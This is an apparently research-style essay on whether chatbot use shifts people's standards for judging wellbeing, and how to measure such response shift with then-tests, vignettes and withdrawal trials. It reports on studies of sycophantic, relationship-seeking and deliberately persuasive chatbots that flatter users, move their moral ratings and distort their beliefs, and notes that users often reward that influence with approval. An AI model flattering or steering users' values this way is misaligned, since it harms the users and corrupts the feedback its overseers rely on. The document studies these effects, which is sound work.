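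A company that relearns its criterion will get different results depending on when it asks people and what it measures. Ratings from people's first few sessions would overstate how much they will enjoy a warm chatbot later. If the company measures how often people come back, or how much they say they'd miss the chatbot, the chatbot could seem to keep improving while people enjoy it less. Attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking models, at 0.5 on a scale where 1 was the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and put the typical 2025 model at about 0.3, not far below the peak.

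### Wellbeing itself hardly moved

Kirk and colleagues measured participants' depression and anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing with standard questionnaires before and after the month. Relationship-seeking AI made no detectable difference. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but tiny average effects. The estimate for social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Participants felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model, but this benefit shrank over the month.

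The topic mattered a little more than the warmth. People assigned to personal conversations ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people assigned to policy debates. Compared with the single-conversation group, the policy debaters improved and the personal-conversation group stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking to an AI about one's feelings may take the place of something more useful without doing direct harm, although the comparison with the single-conversation group was not randomised.

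In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues also found no difference in emotional wellbeing between people who used sycophantic, neutral and challenging AI. An AI can therefore change how people see it and how much they want it over a few weeks without changing their wellbeing much. An operator who sees users' approval rise over such a period should hesitate to conclude that their lives have improved.

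The evidence is less clear for people who choose AI companionship for themselves. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of companion users, summarises research finding that companions can relieve loneliness in the moment by making people feel heard, but that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, especially for people who had little support to begin with. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing through less interaction with other people. Such associations are hard to interpret because isolated people may be more likely to take up a companion. If the link is causal, a fall in companion users' ratings would mean they were worse off, and a criterion ought to register it.

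### Beliefs about the AI and about other people

The largest difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial was in whether people saw the AI as a friend or a tool. On average they still leaned towards "tool", and their view settled after about a week. Beliefs about AI in general took longer to change. A month of using relationship-seeking AI made people more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, but a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

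Such beliefs can distort the chatbot's criterion even if nobody's standard changes. The company's measure *G* includes close friendships. If users begin to count the chatbot as a friend, *G* will rise for the people who use it most, and they will appear to have become less isolated. Whether that is an error depends on whether a chatbot can be a friend. Checking the users' ratings can't settle this, because it is partly a question about what friendship is.

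Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied errors that are easier to identify. Their experiments involved 1,401 people in total, and one is close to Hibbard's proposal that machines learn happiness from faces. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time.

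Fifty new people then did the task. Working alone, they gave almost perfectly balanced answers after some practice. Next they judged 300 groups of faces, seeing the network's answer to each group after giving their own. Their initial answers drifted until they were choosing "sad" 61 per cent of the time. The answers of people who saw other humans' responses instead of the network's did not drift this way. Part of the difference came from how the answers were labelled, because people picked up less of the network's bias when the researchers told them its answers came from another person.

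The network exaggerated the original bias because its training data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot gave it accurate labels with a 3 per cent lean towards "sad", it reproduced that lean, but when they gave it random labels with the same lean, it classified every group as sad because that was the best available guess. Ratings of how well someone's life is going are noisy too, so a model trained to sort lives into good and bad could exaggerate a slight lean among its raters. A method that fits a weight to numerical scores, as the chatbot company does, is much less prone to this because random errors tend to average out.

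In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right. One algorithm overstated the share by 25 points on average. After people had used it for 30 trials, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, up from 0.6 beforehand. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. AI influence can therefore improve human judgement, and a company that discarded every judgement from AI users would lose those improvements along with the errors.

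These two experiments allow a crude estimate of *s* as the share of the AI's bias that people adopted. It is about 0.08 for the dots and, by the last block of trials, about 0.75 for the faces. With an overshoot of 0.1, the chatbot's weight would eventually drift by 0.01 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. Neither experiment measured how people judge lives, but the gap between the estimates is a reason not to take a value for *s* from an experiment just because it is convenient.

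Glickman and Sharot also used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent showed white men. In an experiment with 100 people, participants picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw some of the generated pictures for 1.5 seconds each and picked again. They chose the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent after. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. The researchers did not test how long any of these effects lasted.

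### Different ratings of the same case

A changed standard shows up most clearly when people rate the same case twice, as the chatbot company's users do with its descriptions of lives. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used this method to study moral judgements in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale, including a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

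The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency on acts that a person had rated above 5, and the average rating of these acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0. It argued for strictness on acts the person had rated below 5, and their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. About two weeks later the averages were 6.8 and 4.7, so the changes had not faded. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot stayed the same on average.

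This is the closest evidence to the kind of shift that would corrupt a wellbeing criterion, but some of the shift could have happened without the chatbot. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The neutral condition is a poor check on this because it mixed high and low ratings, whose movements would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses rule the problem out. Even so, the sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the result on strictness. The study suggests that a standard can move after a short conversation and stay moved, but the chatbot was trying to persuade, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots cause this.

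*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Afterwards, they found it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots, with both ratings rising by a little under half a point. Their acceptance of sharing intimate information with an AI rose by about three quarters of a point.

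These are standards about how to live, and within a week they shifted in a direction that would make the chatbot give more weight to validation. But everyone in the study used an AI. Without a comparison group that didn't, the change could have come from taking the survey twice or from spending a week thinking about relationships.

Akbulut and colleagues did randomise personalisation, and it made little difference to most outcomes. One exception was that participants whose chatbot drew on a survey they had filled in beforehand were more comfortable asking human experts for advice at the end of the study than participants with an unpersonalised chatbot, by 0.29 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and is therefore less of a substitute for a person. If they are right, a company's design choices can change how much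 its product affects users' other relationships.

### Asking people to allow for the influence

Raters would have to know what they had picked up from AI before they could discount it at a company's request. In Glickman and Sharot's dots experiment, people reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. Teng and colleagues' participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally convincing.

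In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warning people in advance helps. Each of their 2,610 participants discussed a real dispute from their own life with an AI instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no label, a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, one adding that it might validate them even when they were wrong, or one that also warned of harm to relationships and wellbeing.

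The label that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels made people trust the AI less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But no label significantly changed how much people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The trial doesn't rule out a meaningful effect of warnings. The researchers decided in advance that the smallest effect that would matter was 0.15 standard deviations, and the results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.20 in people's sense of being right. The trial also covered only one conversation, and a warning might work differently on someone who sees it every day. The stronger labels clearly lowered people's opinion of the AI but did not reliably lower their opinion of themselves. A rater who says she doesn't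 trust the chatbot may still have absorbed its view of her life, so a company can't screen its raters by asking how much they trust AI.

### What people approve of in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the topics and the AI's manner. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when nobody is directing them. The team, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, and for users who handed over their value judgements or value-laden decisions to the AI.

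Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Milder cases were much more common in conversations where wellbeing is most likely to come up. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. In the conversations about values, users typically asked who was in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude gave a verdict, and users rarely disputed it.

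Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but we can infer little from this about users' standards, because the method relies on the user recognising the problem within the same conversation. Someone who has adopted Claude's view of her relationship as her own will not see a problem to report.

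The team then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user had visibly come to believe something false. The share was well below average when users had acted on the AI's guidance in ways that went against their values, and many of them expressed regret. Users therefore tended to reward the AI's influence unless they noticed it. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

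The ratings can't show what the same users would have thought of a more careful answer, and people who leave ratings may be unusual. User approval also doesn't directly determine how a finished model behaves. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the preference models that Anthropic trains to be helpful, honest and harmless on 360 prompts designed to invite this behaviour. The model neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour. The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the mix of people leaving feedback had changed.

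### Small effects over a few weeks

Everyday-style conversation had mostly small effects in these trials: about a fifth of a standard deviation in Ibrahim and colleagues' work on sycophancy, and roughly 5 to 15 points out of 100 in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The larger effects came from a chatbot instructed to persuade and from a laboratory task that people repeated hundreds of times. No trial exposed people to an AI for more than four weeks.

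The effects of years of use are hard to predict, because some effects levelled off quickly and others were still growing when the researchers stopped measuring. The shift towards taking problems to a sycophantic AI appeared early in the three weeks and then held steady, and people decided within a week how much they saw Kirk and colleagues' AI as a friend. But people who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than people who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

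For relearning, whether an effect wears off matters more than how large it is. Suppose *s* and the overshoot are both only 0.1. If users keep reverting towards their original standard, the chatbot's weight on validation drifts by about 0.01 in total. If they don't, and the company refits every three months, the weight would drift by 0.2 in five years. The two-week follow-up by Teng and colleagues is the only direct evidence here on whether a changed standard fades, and in their small sample it didn't.

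The AI systems have also changed since. Ibrahim and colleagues used a 2024 version of GPT-4o with instructions to flatter, and few people use a chatbot that flatters so consistently. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 17 models abandoned a firm opinion on an everyday question once a user stated the opposite preference. The rate ranged from 5 to 56 per cent and was lower for more capable models. Users of the best current systems may therefore get less flattery than the people in these trials, but they may not be influenced less, because a chatbot that keeps its opinion can move people towards it.

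Finally, the participants had used AI before. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, a third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but comparing them shows only the effect of a few more weeks with a particular AI. If earlier use had already shifted people's standards, it would have done so in every group, and none of these comparisons would detect it.

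## How to measure whether people's standards have moved

When people who have used an AI rate their friendships lower than people who haven't do, either their friendships are worse or they are judging friendship more strictly. Health researchers have long faced the same problem, because patients with life-threatening illnesses sometimes report that their quality of life is stable or even improving. These researchers use several methods to separate a change in someone's condition from a change in how that person judges it. A company that relearns a wellbeing criterion can use the same methods, but each has known faults.

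### Three ways a rating can change its meaning

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term *response shift* to education research, in a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although interviews suggested the programme had helped them. Howard's team suspected participants had changed their idea of how dogmatic a person must be to deserve a high score. Health researchers later split response shift into three kinds.

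| Kind of change | In a patient | In a chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration: the points on the scale change meaning | She rates her back pain 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic. Now she rates the same back pain 3, because she has known worse. | After months with an endlessly patient chatbot, she gives an equally attentive friend a lower score. |
| Reprioritisation: some parts of life come to matter more | After a car crash leaves her with a permanent disability, relationships matter more to her than physical functioning. | Her weight on validation rises from 0.2 to 0.6. |
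| Reconceptualisation: the thing she is rating changes | After a depression, she counts exhaustion as part of her mental health. | She starts to count the chatbot as a close friend. |

The company behind the support chatbot can tell recalibration from reprioritisation if it asks users to rate both isolated and sociable lives. Suppose the isolated life has *V* = 8 for validation and *G* = 3 for other goods, and the sociable life has *V* = 4 and *G* = 7. If users' weight on validation rises from 0.2 to 0.6, their rating of the isolated life rises from 4 to 6 and their rating of the sociable life falls from 6.4 to 5.2. If users have simply become stricter raters, both ratings fall. A company that asked only about isolated lives would mistake this strictness for a change in priorities. If all ratings dropped by one point, the isolated life would fall from 4 to 3, and the company would wrongly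 infer that users now gave validation zero weight.

To detect reconceptualisation, researchers have to ask people what they have in mind. In one method, patients name the five areas that matter most to their quality of life and divide 100 points among them. If they do this again later, a change in the points suggests reprioritisation and a change in the list suggests reconceptualisation. The company could also ask users to list their close friends and check whether they include the chatbot.

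Response shift is common in patients but usually small. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 detected it. That proportion overstates how common it is, because the average study tested for more than 30 effects and counted if it detected just one. Of the 4,868 effects tested, 16 per cent showed a response shift. Where the reviewers could calculate effect sizes, the medians for recalibration were mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, and those for reprioritisation and reconceptualisation were rarely above 0.15. These medians may be too high, because studies were much more likely to have detected the effects whose sizes are known.

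Even so, a typical recalibration is about as large as the effect in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, where sycophantic AI lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives by 0.20 standard deviations. A recalibration of that size could account for the whole result.

Vanier and colleagues define response shift as any change in scores that a change in the thing being measured does not fully explain. By this definition, a stricter standard distorts the ratings if the company wants to know how good users' friendships are, but not if it defines wellbeing as users' own judgments of their lives.

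### Asking people to rate their past again

Howard and colleagues also proposed a way to detect the shift, called the *then-test*. People rate their condition at the start and again at the end. Right after the second rating, they look back and rate their starting condition again.

Suppose a user rates her friendships 7 in January and 6 in June, and in June she also re-rates her January friendships as a 5. Her original scores fell by a point, which suggests that her friendships got worse. But by her June standard they improved by a point, and that standard is two points stricter than the one she used in January.

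This works only if she applies the same standard to both of her June answers and remembers January accurately. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, checked both assumptions by having 24 cancer patients think aloud as they answered seven questions. The patients answered before radiotherapy and again about six weeks later, when they also answered retrospectively about how they had been before treatment. They changed their standard of comparison 83 times between the current and retrospective answers, and 70 times between the original and current ones. If the then-test worked as intended, they would have changed it less often between the current and retrospective answers.

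The patients' memories were no better. Patients referred to the same period and described their condition as they had the first time in only 60 of 162 retrospective answers. One answer should have covered the week before the first interview, but described the patient's life before he had cancer. In another, the patient repeated the score they had just given for the present. Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues conclude that the then-test may replace one set of biases with another. Their sample was small, but a few forgetful patients are unlikely to account for mismatches in more than half of the answers.

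People may also infer how they used to feel from a theory about how they have changed. Someone who expected a chatbot to help her may remember being lonelier than she was, and the result would look just like recalibration. The then-test is easy to run, and over half of the studies in Sawatzky and colleagues' review used it, but a company should treat a positive result as a reason to run a better test.

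### Having everyone rate the same described lives

An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an invented person, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) explain in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* that the person is the same for every respondent, so if people rate her differently, they must be using the scale differently. Researchers can then correct self-ratings for this difference. *Do Danes and Italians rate life satisfaction in the same way?* applies the method to older people in ten European countries and finds that differences in how they use the scale explain much of the raw difference in life satisfaction.

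Suppose the chatbot company compares its users with a control group that has not used the chatbot. Both groups rate their own friendships on a 7-point scale, then rate the friendships described in a set of vignettes.

| Average rating | Exposed group | Control group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own friendships | 5.50 | 5.70 | −0.20 |
| Friendships in the vignettes | 4.80 | 4.95 | −0.15 |
| Gap that the vignettes do not explain | | | −0.05 |

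The exposed group rates identical friendships 0.15 points more harshly. If its members judge their own friendships just as harshly, 0.15 of the 0.20 gap comes from a shift in standards, and at most 0.05 reflects a real difference in their friendships.

This calculation relies on two assumptions. *Vignette equivalence* means both groups picture the same situation when they read a vignette. It fails if chatbot users read about a woman who sees her friends once a month and assume she has an AI to talk to in between. *Response consistency* means people judge themselves by the standard they apply to others. It fails if users have come to expect more of their own friends but not of other people's.

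The company can calculate how much a failure of response consistency would matter. Let *k* be the share of the vignette shift that people apply to their own friendships. The real difference in friendships is then −0.20 + 0.15*k*. If people apply only half of the shift, the real difference is −0.125, and most of the gap comes from the friendships rather than from people's standards. If the shift is a third larger for their own friendships than for those in the vignettes, the real difference is zero.

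Both assumptions have failed in practice. *Slipping Anchor? (2011)* rejects both for older English people's ratings of their physical and cognitive functioning. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, which covers eight countries in Africa and Asia, finds both violated in comparisons between countries, though vignette equivalence held within some of them. The within-country result is mildly encouraging for AI trials that randomly assign people from one population. Those groups should read a vignette alike at the start because they don't differ in background as people from different countries do, so any later difference in how they read it would have to come from the exposure.

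Exposure to AI could well change how people interpret the vignettes themselves. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* warns that people who have had a health problem may rate a vignette about it differently from people who haven't. Chatbot users have felt validated by a machine, so vignettes about validation are the ones they are most likely to interpret differently from other people.

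The company can test response consistency with a design from *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. Participants described and rated their own health, then in a later interview rated vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. A chatbot user could describe and rate her friendships in March, then rate the same description in May as if it were someone else's. If exposed users consistently rate their own friendships in March more harshly than they rate the descriptions in May, and the control group doesn't, the vignettes underestimate the shift.

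### How precise the answer can be

The leftover 0.05 in the example is smaller than its likely margin of error. Suppose each group has 340 people and ratings have a standard deviation of 0.95 points, roughly as in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. Each of the two gaps then has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.14. If people's ratings of themselves and of the vignettes are unrelated, the margin on the difference between the gaps is about 0.20. The company could say that the exposed group probably judges friendship more strictly, but not whether friendships had also suffered. Reducing the margin on that difference to 0.05 would take about 5,500 people per group. Asking each person to rate several vignettes would make the vignette gap more precise, but not the gap in self-ratings.

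Subtracting one gap from another also assumes that a one-point difference means the same everywhere on the scale. Lepinteur examined results from more than 80 economics papers and found that if people use the scale unevenly, the direction of an effect usually stays the same, but comparisons between effect sizes become unreliable. The estimate that about three quarters of the gap is a standard shift is a comparison between sizes.

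*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports a related problem in a survey of 3,358 people. Many demographic groups used the scale in much the same way on questions with an average answer near 70 out of 100, but differently on questions with an average near 55. Vignettes should therefore describe lives that people rate about as highly as their own. In the invented example, the vignettes' average rating is almost a point lower than the average people give their own lives, which is a weakness.

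Benjamin and colleagues also asked questions unrelated to anyone's life, such as how dark a circle is. They estimate that about three fifths of the variation in how people used the scale was common to all kinds of question. The chatbot company could add the circle questions to its own survey. If exposed users rate both the circles and the friendship vignettes lower than the control group does, they have become stricter raters in general. If they rate only the vignettes lower, the change is more likely to concern friendship itself.

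### Rating a fixed set of cases again and again

Vignettes can also track one group over time. The company keeps a set of described lives unchanged and mixes some of them into every refit, so any change in how those lives are rated must come from the raters.

But people's ratings of an unchanged case vary anyway. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate the overall quality of research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was the same both times. The researchers did not know it would be repeated. The test-retest reliability of its ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. An individual's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the change could be distinguished from ordinary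 inconsistency.

The noise averages out over a group, but slowly. With raters this inconsistent, a company would need about 860 people, each rating one case twice, to measure an average shift to within 0.15 points. If it flagged individual users whose standards seemed to have moved, most of the flags would be due to noise.

The repeated idea also changed how the study's main result looked. Between rounds, the team tuned its AI system to the first set of ratings. The AI's ideas then scored 0.29 points higher, but the unchanged idea also scored 0.44 points higher. After subtracting each person's own drift, Zhang and colleagues found no improvement. However, the rise for the unchanged idea was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), and the corrected result was compatible with anything from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45. The experiment shows that a team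 can't assume higher ratings mean a better system, but it doesn't establish that the tuning achieved nothing.

The researchers did not significantly change how they weighted eight criteria, such as originality and clarity. In response-shift terms, any movement looked more like recalibration than reprioritisation. That distinction would matter to the chatbot company, because scores could rise generally without changing the weight on validation.

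Zhang and colleagues could not explain the variation. The order of the ideas, the time of day and the length of the gap made no detectable difference. Participants may have become more familiar with the rating form, or their field may have changed. They had also read several AI-generated ideas, which is another possible cause. A company that sees ratings of its fixed cases drift has the same difficulty. It can attribute the drift to its chatbot only by comparing users with people who don't use it.

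### Comparison groups and taking the technology away

Random assignment makes two groups alike on average before either uses the AI. As Benjamin and colleagues point out, it accounts for differences in how people use a rating scale only if the treatment doesn't change scale use. Researchers often overlook this condition. Here the treatment may well change how people use the scale, so a randomised trial also needs vignettes or fixed cases.

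The company could build such a trial into its launch by giving some willing customers, picked at random, access a year later than everyone else. At every refit, both groups would rate their own lives, the vignettes and the circles, and report things they can count, such as how many times they saw a friend last week. A gap between the groups in vignette ratings suggests that standards have shifted, while a gap in how often they saw friends suggests that their lives have changed.

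It is hard to keep a group unexposed, though. Nothing stops the waiting customers from using a rival's chatbot. If half of them do and it affects them just as much, a true shift of 0.15 will appear as 0.075. (Whether the waiting customers' judgements should also serve as the standard for the criterion is a separate question.)

Asking people to stop using chatbots can show whether a shift in their standards wears off, which strongly affects how far the criterion drifts over many refits. Suppose the exposed group rates the vignettes 4.80 and the control group 4.95. The company then pays a random half of the exposed group to stop using chatbots for two months. If their average rises to 4.90 and the other half stays at 4.80, two thirds of the shift has gone. If both halves stay at 4.80, people do not return to their original standard within two months of stopping.

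The model for such studies is a Facebook experiment by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported slightly higher wellbeing, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Afterwards, they used Facebook less than the control group did and wanted less money to give it up again.

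People who had spent a month without Facebook put a lower price on it than people who were still using it did. Someone who asked only current users would have got the higher figure and could not have known that it depended on continued use. Anyone who relearns a criterion from current users runs the same risk.

The rise in wellbeing is harder to interpret, because people may have felt better or may have rated their lives by a lower standard once they stopped seeing other people's holidays. Vignettes would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

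*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports larger experiments from before the 2020 US election. Six weeks without Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04. The comparison group deactivated their accounts for only the first week. Both groups went through the disruption of leaving, so the difference between them reflects the length of the absence.

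Researchers would find it harder to keep people off chatbots than off Facebook. They can check whether a Facebook account is active, but someone who gives up one chatbot can open another, and many phones and search engines include an assistant. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew sadder as the end of their conversations approached, so ratings from the first days without chatbots might mostly reflect that people miss them. The people who agree to stop may also be the least attached, and so not the ones whose standards have moved furthest.

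None of the trials of conversational AI in the previous section was designed to take chatbots away from people who already relied on them. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial had a group that wasn't given a chatbot, but people in that group may have kept using whatever they used before. A withdrawal trial with vignettes would fill the largest gap in the evidence on whether shifted standards recover.

### When raters agree because they share an error

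Developers often judge ratings by how well the raters agree. Agreement is a good sign if raters make independent mistakes, because those rarely coincide. But if raters have all used the same chatbot, their standards may have drifted in the same direction, which would make them agree more.

Suppose 100 people who have never used a chatbot give the isolated life scores between 2 and 6, with an average of 4, while 100 chatbot users all give it a 6. The users look like far better raters on any measure of agreement, but they may agree only because of the chatbot.

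Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about paid raters who work under stressful conditions. If the strain changes what raters prefer in an AI's answers, it may shift everyone's preferences in the same way. Averaging would then not remove the error, and checks for agreement between raters would not catch it. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but presents no data showing that it happens.

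The statistical part of the argument holds whatever the source of the shared error. If the errors of *n* raters have an average correlation of *r*, their mean is only as precise as the mean of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent raters. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and hiring another 9,000 from the same population would barely improve the precision.

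The formula covers errors that could fall in either direction. If exposure to AI pushes everyone towards validation, the average will be off by the full size of that push, no matter how many people give ratings. The company would learn more from a few dozen raters with a different history of AI use than from thousands more of its own customers.

### Suggestions, training and the wording of the question

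To save time, a company might let an AI propose a score for each life and ask people to correct it. *Bias in the Loop (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025)* shows that people can miss an AI's errors even when there is a right answer. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82 per cent of the planted typing errors, but only 31 per cent of the planted errors that required understanding the rules to spot. When they had to supply the correct figure themselves, they made fewer corrections and let more of the AI's mistakes through. The chance of a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference.

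Scoring a life is more like applying the rules than spotting a typing error, and there is no answer key to check a suggested score against. Raters who see the same suggestion will tend to agree, which makes their ratings look more reliable than they are. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure how much the suggestions changed people's answers. The company can measure this by hiding the AI's score from a random share of raters and comparing the two sets of ratings.

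People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more of the planted errors, so sceptics might be better at checking suggested scores. But recruiting only sceptics would not exclude raters whose standards had shifted, because people can distrust a chatbot and still absorb views from its answers.

Ratings can also change without any influence from AI. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues deliberately changed the preferences that people expressed. Participants compared two short journeys by a vehicle that gained or lost points as it moved around a map. One journey might collect more points while the other showed better decisions, and people could reasonably prefer either. The researchers tried displaying the relevant totals, training people to judge in a particular way, and rewording the question. Each method moved choices significantly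 towards at least one of the patterns the researchers wanted. Rewording had the least consistent effect, and training did not always carry over to a new task.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they valued. The same effect is a hazard for a company that relearns a criterion. If the company redesigns its rating page to show each person's validation score in large type, the weight on validation could rise at the next refit even though no user's standard had changed. New instructions for raters could also cause this, as could changing the question from "How well is this life going?" to "How would you feel if this were your life?"

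The fixed cases therefore need the same wording, scale, order and rater training every time. When the company has to change something, it can show the old and new versions to random halves of its raters in the same week. Any difference between the halves is the effect of the redesign, which the company can subtract before comparing new ratings with old ones.

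## Using judgements made before AI exposure

Suppose the fixed cases show that the support chatbot's users have changed their standard, raising the weight they put on validation from 0.20 to 0.60. Before the company builds 0.60 into its criterion, it needs to know how people would judge the same lives if AI had not influenced their judgement. A *pre-exposure baseline* is an estimate of this. To get one, the company can look up ratings that people gave before they used AI, ask people who still hardly use it, or estimate what its users' standards would be today without the chatbot.

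### An archive of old ratings

To build an archive, the company asks several hundred people to rate its fixed cases before the chatbot's launch. It stores their answers, the exact wording of the questions, the raters' ages and circumstances, and how much they already used AI. It should also ask people to explain their ratings at the time, because if it asks them five years later, AI may have influenced their explanations.

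A company that launched without an archive might use older surveys, but respondents to these mostly scored their own lives. An analyst could calculate how much higher people with close friends scored and use the difference as a rough weight on friendship. But satisfied people may also find it easier to make friends, which would inflate that weight.

Old and new vignette ratings are comparable only if both groups of raters pictured the same lives. Someone who read in 2019 about a woman who "always has somebody to listen to her" would have pictured a person, not a chatbot. The company can test for this by asking people with little AI exposure to rate the original descriptions again, along with new versions that specify who or what is listening. If their ratings match the archived ones for the original descriptions but differ for the chatbot versions, the archive is accurate but doesn't cover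 the new cases. If their ratings differ even for the original descriptions, opinions may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI, or today's low-exposure people may never have been typical.

More data won't settle whether an old standard should still be used. Raters in 1955 might well have rated a woman's life lower because she put a career before marriage. Few people would want to base a wellbeing criterion on that judgement, even though no AI had influenced it.

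### People who hardly use AI

The company can also recruit raters who don't use AI today, but their numbers are falling fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in the summer of 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. In Germany, generative AI use among 16- to 74-year-olds rose from 32 to 42 per cent in a year, according to the Statistisches Bundesamt's *42 % der 16- bis 74-Jährigen in Deutschland nutzen 2026 generative KI-Tools* (2026). Bulgaria's share doubled in a year, from 22.5 to 45.3 per cent, according to official figures in Vesti.bg's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, BgGPT* (2026). Centrum.cz's *Češi ve velkém objevují umělou inteligenci* (2026) reports that Czech use rose by 24 percentage points over the same period.

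The people who still do not use AI are disproportionately old. The table shows the share of each age group that did not use AI in 2026. The US figures come from Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) and the German ones from etailment's *KI-Nutzung 2026* (2026).

| Country | Young adults not using AI | Older adults not using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% (ages 18–29) | 77% (65 and over) | Pew Research Center |
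| Germany | 40% (16–24) | 88% (65–74) | etailment |
| Bulgaria | 30% (16–24) | 88% (65–74) | Vesti.bg |
| Czechia | under 10% (16–24) | 83% (over 65) | Centrum.cz |

Older Americans are now starting to use ChatGPT too. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of those aged 65 and over who used it rose from 10 to 19 per cent, while the share of those under 30 rose from 58 to 61 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). Two thirds of US non-users say they are unlikely to start within a year, but 21 per cent say they are at least somewhat likely to. If all of them did, non-users would fall from 51 to about 40 per cent of adults in a year, roughly the recent rate of decline.

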